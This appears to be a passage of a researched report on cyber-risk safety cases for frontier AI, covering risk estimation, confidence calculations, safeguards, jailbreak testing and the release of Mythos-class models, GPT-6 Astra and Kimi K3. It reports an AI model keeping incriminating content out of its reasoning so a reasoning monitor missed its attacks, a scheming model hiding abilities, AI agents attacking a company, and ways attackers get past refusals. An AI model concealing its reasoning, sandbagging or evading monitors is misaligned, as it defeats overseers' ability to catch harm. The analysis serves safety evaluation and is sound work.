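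In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. AI sometimes led to more attacks and sometimes to more successful or more damaging ones.

The estimates vary so much that the totals mean little. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' 90% range for the chance of getting into the network was 18–93% with the AI of autumn 2025 and 25–92% with a model that solves every task. For the number of criminal groups, the ranges were 4–58 and 5–64. The ranges for the two levels of AI overlap almost completely, so these estimates are a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Multiplying the four estimates can also compound their errors. If they were all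 too high or all too low by a factor of two, the total would be wrong by a factor of 16.

Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, usually within 6%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated one. Some human answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate for every task.

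In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave ranges narrower than those in the baseline, which removed some high values and lowered the average. A developer who cited the fall as evidence of safety could therefore be relying partly on an artefact of the method.

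The benchmarks are also a poor match for some of the factors. The researchers used Cybench to estimate the effect on ransom negotiations because it contains cryptography tasks, but they acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal. The models leave out any improvement in defences, which tends to overstate the risk. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, an appropriate assumption for an inability argument.

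An expected loss can also hide the outcomes a safety framework is meant to prevent. A yearly average of $102 million could come from 128 attacks on small companies, or from a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, and that experts find extreme events hard to estimate.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. This supports Goemans and colleagues' judgement that the necessary rigour is not yet available, even though the calculations now exist. The stronger reason to quantify risk is that it makes disagreements specific. Without numbers, the two groups in the pilot might both have called the risk "moderate" and never discovered that one estimate was nearly twice the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that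 expert estimates may be necessary where historical data are sparse, but that researchers have hardly explored the limits of such estimates for frontier AI.

### Confidence in the conclusion

Even a good estimate of the risk would not show how far to trust the argument behind it. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. This 95% success rate describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. Similarly, when a developer claims that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a reader can ask how likely it is that the argument for this claim is sound.

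The template treats each claim as true once the developer has supported it, without assigning it a probability. Goemans and colleagues suggested that later work could add probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried this in February 2025 with Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer builds the case for safety and checks its logic, then searches for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The developer assigns a probability only to an argument that has passed the logical check.

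Assurance 2.0 also asks how much a piece of evidence adds. One measure is:

weight = P(C given E) − P(C)

P(C) is the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C given E) is the probability after seeing it. Suppose reviewers are already 90% sure that a small, old model cannot exploit a certain kind of flaw. If the model then fails a test and their confidence rises to 92%, the test has added only two percentage points, although 92% sounds like strong support. A second test adds most when its result is expected if the claim is true but would be surprising given the first test alone. Repeating a similar CTF suite therefore adds less than running a different kind of test.

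Some probabilities are easy to assign, such as whether a model scored below a threshold, because they follow almost directly from the test record. Others are forecasts, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day. To estimate these, Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 50 simulated experts, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 past forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched the actual outcomes better than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

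The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, the highest being that attackers may have better training data than the evaluators. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model could keep hiding its abilities despite fine-tuning. If these estimates are right and the defeaters are independent, the chance that none of them holds is about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters with further work, so the estimates apply to the unfinished template and not to any real safety case.

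The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the process, which shows that the method is consistent. The estimates could still be wrong, because a panel made up of one model can repeat the same mistake 50 times. The model's success on general forecasting questions is also limited evidence that it can judge a specialised cyber argument.

### Searching for defeaters

A probability can account only for doubts that somebody has raised. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose three rounds of searching for defeaters. The team that writes the safety case looks for weaknesses first, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Other colleagues then do the same, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The developer revises the case after each round.

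Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist. One item is to check whether "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the tree than in the claims that support it. If it does, the tests may establish less than the conclusion requires. Another item is to check for confirmation bias. A developer might notice that its proxy task is unusually difficult and replace it with an easier one, because failure on an easier task is better evidence of inability.

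In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt, or "defeater", leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim above it. Confidence in other parts of the argument cannot make up for this. Reviewers may accept a minor doubt as a residual risk, but they first have to assess how likely and how serious the harm would be, and the method does not specify how.

### How doubt accumulates

Barrett and colleagues show the effect of combining many claims with part of their sketch about novel attacks. Their seven-day limit for withdrawing the system depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the system down within one more. Each of these three claims has some evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. A further side-claim is that no delays occur between the steps. That makes seven parts, to which Barrett and colleagues gave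 hypothetical probabilities:

| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delays between the steps | – | 80% | 80% |

If the parts are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the last column, about 17%, even though each of the seven probabilities is at least 60%. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts (40%, 20%, 10% and so on) from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so this method doesn't guarantee any confidence.

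To reach 95% overall, each of the seven parts would need a confidence of about 99.3%. The same calculation shows what happens in longer arguments:

| Number of parts | Overall confidence if each part is 95% certain | Overall confidence if each part is 99% certain | Certainty each part needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.9% |

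A full cyber safety case would probably have more than 50 parts, since each risk model needs its own tasks, thresholds, setups and results. An expert is unlikely to have a good basis for claiming 99.9% confidence that a set of CTF tasks represents attacks on power stations. But even 95% confidence may be too low for a severe risk, and Assurance 2.0 does not set a required level.

The product may be lower than the true probability, because detection, revision and shutdown share staff and a budget, so if one works well the others probably do too. The method also penalises thoroughness, since a developer who splits a vague claim into ten precise ones may end up with a lower figure than one who leaves it vague. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but the number then depends on another judgement.

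Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two independent monitoring methods each have an 80% chance of detecting a new attack, there is a 96% chance that at least one will detect it. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of watching criminals' online forums and sharing intelligence with companies' security teams. The gain is smaller if the methods tend to miss the same attacks.

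Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument and finding its weakest parts, but not as an absolute measure of trust. Bloomfield and Rushby take the same view of their own method. Many practitioners are more sceptical. In a study of 19 practitioners cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view.

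A developer can reach high confidence more easily by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues suggest claiming only that cyber misuse has at most a given probability of causing more than a given amount of harm. A developer could be much more confident in this claim, but would need the kind of risk estimate that Goemans and colleagues wanted to avoid. A qualitative threshold therefore avoids false precision about the risk, but makes it harder to say how confident anyone should be in the conclusion.

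### The criticism from safety engineering

Both approaches take the structure of the AI safety case for granted, but Feakins and colleagues question it. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power, where a safety case reports the results of a long process of risk management. They argue that if AI developers adopt the document without the process, the record of those industries is no longer a reason to trust it.

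That process starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers identify possible sources of harm and the events that could cause it. They remove hazards where they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and document the risk that remains. A named person or organisation must then accept that risk or do more to reduce it. Engineers repeat this from the first design until the system is retired. For a language model, the process would include decisions, made long before anyone runs a cyber test, about what to leave out of the training data.

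In Britain, safety law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the effort or expense of reducing them further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An inability argument does not require this. It succeeds if a model scores just below the threshold, even when an easy change in training would have made the model much less useful to criminals.

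Goemans and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism in 2024. They wrote that methods from other industries offer only a foundation and do not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. They considered a full safety case for a frontier model's whole life infeasible at the time, and presented the template as a building block for one. They also asked developers to carry out a risk analysis and mentioned two established forms of hazard analysis. This is a fair defence of the template as a proof of concept, but it does not help a developer who fills in the template and skips the risk analysis, because the test results would not reveal the omission.

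The list of risk models partly serves as a hazard analysis, and Feakins and colleagues themselves see a similarity between their hazardous events and AI researchers' threat models. SaferAI's scenarios go further by tracing an attack from the first attempt to the financial damage. But both the list and the scenarios start with an attacker who already has a finished model, so neither answers the objection about development.

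Feakins and colleagues do not require numbers, however, because they regard qualitative arguments as an accepted method in safety engineering and expect many quantitative techniques to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. A missing hazard analysis is therefore a separate problem from a missing number, and a developer could fix one without the other.

### Completeness

A hazard analysis, a risk estimate and a confidence calculation all depend on a list of things to consider. Goemans and colleagues ask how a developer can know that it has identified every relevant risk model, or how many evaluation setups are enough, and call this "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. Their template contains six claims that a list or selection is adequate, covering the types of danger, the division into conventional and novel attacks, the risk models, the aspects of the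 proxy tasks, the evaluation setups and the reasons why a test might understate ability. They suggest support for three of these claims, such as expert input or outside review, and leave the other three as assumptions without evidence.

Low test scores cannot make up for a gap in the list of risk models. If reviewers are only 80% sure that the list includes every important one, their confidence in the conclusion cannot exceed 80%, however many tests the AI model fails. Even 80% is hard to justify, because nobody has a record of how often such lists turned out to be complete, and the template itself left out autonomous attacks.

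The SaferAI study shows how a reasonable selection method can create such a gap. Murray and colleagues reduced the possible combinations of attacker, target and attack to nine by favouring attacks that had been common in the past and removing combinations they considered unrealistic, such as a hobbyist hacker attacking critical infrastructure. That example is very close to the template's main risk model, in which a data analyst attacks critical infrastructure with the help of AI. It would be alarming if a model made such an attack possible because it is unrealistic without AI.

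Murray and colleagues recognise that their formula gives a risk of zero for any attack that never happens today, however much uplift AI provides, because it multiplies that uplift by a number of attackers that is zero. The analyst would have to estimate, with no current attacks to go on, how many people would attempt the attack once AI made it feasible. A developer also cannot add up the nine scenarios to find a model's total effect on cyber risk, because the researchers defined each one narrowly to make it easier to estimate.

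Attacks that nobody has imagined are harder still. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to catch them, but Barrett and colleagues found that this leads back to the original problem. Monitoring may miss an unknown kind of attack. Assurance 2.0 allows a developer to accept the remaining doubt only after assessing the risk, and nobody can properly assess the risk of an attack they cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability of targeted systems to withstand or recover from attacks. A developer would then need evidence about hospitals, power companies and other possible targets, most of which it does not control.

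## Deciding on release when inability can no longer be shown

If a model genuinely passes the performance threshold, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. Releasing it may still be acceptable. In the example of the robber and the diamond, an adult is able to steal the diamond, but not while locked in a jail cell. The developer therefore has to explain what would stop someone from using the model's ability to cause harm.

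### Safeguards, limited access and benefits

One alternative that Goemans and colleagues mention is a control argument, in which the developer claims that safeguards prevent the system from doing the harmful thing. These safeguards may include training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous requests, and staff who close suspicious accounts. The developer can also restrict the most dangerous abilities to people it has vetted. Or someone may decide that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

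A safeguard argument claims that attackers cannot get past the safeguards. Like an inability argument, it relies largely on failed attempts, in this case by a red team trying to misuse the model. A red team that lacks skill, time or ideas makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, just as poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

Limited access requires evidence about people, which CTF tasks do not provide. The developer has to show that it checks who its users are, that they will not pass their access on, and that criminals cannot easily steal their accounts.

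Benefits are hard to weigh against risks because both come from the same ability. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital's staff fix them or help a ransomware gang exploit them, depending on who uses it first. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of the safety case because the acceptable level of risk already reflects them. Citing them again in the safety case would count them twice. They describe setting the acceptable level as a normative exercise, meaning that it depends on a judgement about values.

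Goemans and colleagues do not say who should make this judgement. The developers of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 announced the releases and in effect decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

### Anthropic's restricted and public models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first considered the model too dangerous to release. The model was clearly good at building exploits, so Anthropic could not justify release by arguing that the model lacked this ability. It relied instead on limiting access, which gave its partners a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

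On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 does not respond to certain requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic passes these to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's acknowledgement that without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage".

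Anthropic also offered the same underlying model with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5. SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (2026) reports that this version went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government.

The main difference between Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June, and the model it had restricted in April was the safeguards. Anthropic did not base the release on a finding that Fable 5 was less capable. Its argument for the release therefore depends on its classifiers recognising dangerous requests and on Opus 4.8 being safe enough to receive them.

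There is little public evidence for the first claim. The news site VKTR reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is useful to customers who worry about interruptions. But attackers probably account for a tiny share of sessions, so the figure would be about the same whether the classifiers caught nearly all attackers or missed half of them.

The second claim is not obvious either. Claude Code solved RAND's hacking challenges for less than $20 with models including Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series as Opus 4.8. A data analyst whose request goes to Opus 4.8 might therefore still get useful help, unless it refuses too.

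For Mythos 5, Anthropic relies more on choosing the right users. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only. Limited access can fail too. VKTR also carried a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

### The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, but OpenAI released it to the public because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework sets for release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

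OpenAI's system card covers harm that could come from criminals misusing Astra or from Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The misuse scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. For each, OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. These criteria are broader than the template's definition of uplift because they also include savings in time and cost.

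OpenAI uses several layers of protection against misuse. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Fast classifiers scan every conversation for dangerous topics and pass suspicious conversations to a second model, which can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor patterns inside Astra while it writes and pause the output if they suggest harmful content. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the accounts of users who repeatedly attempt misuse.

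The access limits greatly affect what users can do. When OpenAI tested requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. But a criminal who took over a Daybreak Blue account would have the same access, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and includes compromised accounts in its threat model. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

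### What a refusal rate of 91.5% leaves open

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse.

The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expects those models to have lower refusal rates. If the published figures come from this set, the prompts were designed to defeat models like Sol but not Astra. But to test whether the improvement would carry over, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data.

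The remaining 8.5% also matters, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 36% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once in five attempts, and an 83% chance in 20. For Sol, the same calculation gives a 93% chance in five attempts. But real attempts are not independent. Some prompts may work almost every time and others never, so someone who finds or buys a working prompt may need only one attempt.

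A more relevant test from OpenAI let attackers adapt to the model's answers over a conversation. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withstood all of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

Both tests leave out the other layers of protection, so they probably overstate how often an attacker would succeed against the released product. Suppose the filters stop nine in ten harmful requests. Only 0.85% would then get past both Astra and the filters, provided that prompts that get past Astra are no more likely than others to get past the filters. A clever attacker would look for prompts that get past both, which could raise that share.

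OpenAI therefore also tested the model together with its safeguards. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations of them, produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI's automated search for new jailbreaks found some that made the model help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing power for the attacking models. Four outside companies also tested the safeguards, with feedback on which layer blocked each request, and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

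This is much better evidence than the refusal rate, because the testers attacked the whole system and had information that ordinary criminals lack. It still doesn't show that the safeguards will hold. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, probably exist for any such model, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. An attacker can also divide an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI includes this in its threat model, but a refusal rate for single requests does not measure it.

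Evidence about the second danger, that Astra might do harm without a malicious user, is mixed. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop a task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm could occur before the monitor intervenes. Astra is also better than Sol at keeping incriminating content out of its written reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy. When Astra had information that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that monitor missed many more of the successful attacks, but a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on monitoring actions.

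OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient with the help of an internal Safeguards Report. The public system card summarises the report but omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that Astra is difficult to misuse, and probably more difficult than Sol. But OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much risk remains or of how much would have been unacceptable, so outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

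### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment, which they called preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small set of tests.

The two tests were ExploitBench, with its 41 known flaws, and The Last Ones, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. For comparison, the institutes used American closed-weight models with their system-level safeguards disabled, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model as of June.

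| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading models, especially at building complete exploits. It had no successes on the 41 flaws, but even if these were a random sample of similar flaws, its true success rate could be as high as about 7%. The estimate of its overall cyber ability is also less certain than those for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

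The single complete attack on The Last Ones matters more for an inability argument. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access, so Moonshot could not have argued that the model is unable to attack this kind of target.

It could not have used safeguards to justify release either, because the institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, but the public versions of those models have them. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

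### Release that cannot be reversed

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, letting anyone run the model on their own machines. A licence may influence law-abiding companies, but it does not stop criminals from downloading the model.

Goemans and colleagues write that a safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight and a more "future-proof" approach to risk modelling, because nobody can recall published copies. They also warn that monitoring may not catch harm from copies in time. The developer of a hosted model can block a new jailbreak the same day it discovers it, and can withdraw the model if it discovers a new type of attack. The template's argument about novel attacks relies on these measures, so it fails almost entirely for open-weight models.

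The evidence also has to cover what attackers can change. People who have the weights can leave out the developer's filters and train the model to stop refusing, so tests with safeguards on are weak evidence of what attackers will be able to do. Attackers can also keep improving the model for as long as it remains useful, so a developer would need to show that it stays below the threshold even with improvements that nobody has invented yet. On weakly defended networks, Kimi K3 had no margin below the threshold to allow for any improvement.

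The timing made this worse, because UK AISI intended to test Kimi K3 on its usual set of tasks once the weights were public. If those fuller tests had revealed a more serious ability, the release could not have been reversed. Anthropic, by contrast, could give a few organisations access in April and decide on wider access later.

A defender of open release could reasonably reply that what matters is the additional risk, since attackers already have other models. But Kimi K3 did add to what anyone could download, because it outperformed the previous month's best open-weight model on both tests. The benefits of open release are a better argument for it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July.

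The spread of open models also limits how much a developer can achieve by restricting its own. After Mythos Preview was announced, a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that this class of capability was likely to spread and that containing a single model would not stop it. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the UK institute's finding that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models shrank in 2026. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, although less reliably. Restricting a model may therefore give defenders a few months, which help only if they use them to prepare.

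### How governments have responded

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the Zero Energy results to advise potential targets. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It expected defenders could probably detect such attacks.

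The NCSC told organisations to disconnect systems from the internet if they do not need to be online, and to install security updates on the rest within hours. It also advised them to take offline any old systems they cannot scan, update or monitor, to use stronger logins, and to keep tested backups. It added that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

This advice needs less evidence than a release decision does. The NCSC says none of it is new, so organisations would benefit from following it even if the Astra models did poorly against real defenders. But a developer that released the models, wrongly assuming they would do poorly, could put many other people at risk.

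The NCSC also used the results to estimate when open-weight models will have comparable ability. It expects this to happen during 2027, because open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. Organisations therefore have to prepare for attackers who face none of OpenAI's safeguards, whatever OpenAI decides about access to Astra.

Reports of real attacks suggest that weaker models already matter. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued updates at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked the increase to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools gave attackers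 no new abilities, but let them exploit familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

The NCSC's explanation gives no reason to blame Astra for the increase, although it began in the month OpenAI released that model. The explanation also shows a weakness in arguments that rely on controlling accounts, since resellers can give access to people the developer would have rejected. The attacks caused harm that the template's definition of uplift leaves out.

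Government tests have also served as an outside check on a developer's judgement. According to Constantin, the UK institute said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. This confirmation came three months after GPT-6 Astra was released. Governments without their own results have had to rely more on developers. For example, NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* cites Anthropic for its description of Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit zero-days.

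The US government has taken part in decisions about access as well as in testing. It helped to run Project Glasswing, and VKTR reported in June that it was also working with Anthropic to give more users access to Mythos 5 over time. This gives the government some say in judging what risk is acceptable, a question that Goemans and colleagues left outside the safety case. The American and British institutes published findings on what Kimi K3 could do but made no recommendation on whether Moonshot should release the weights.
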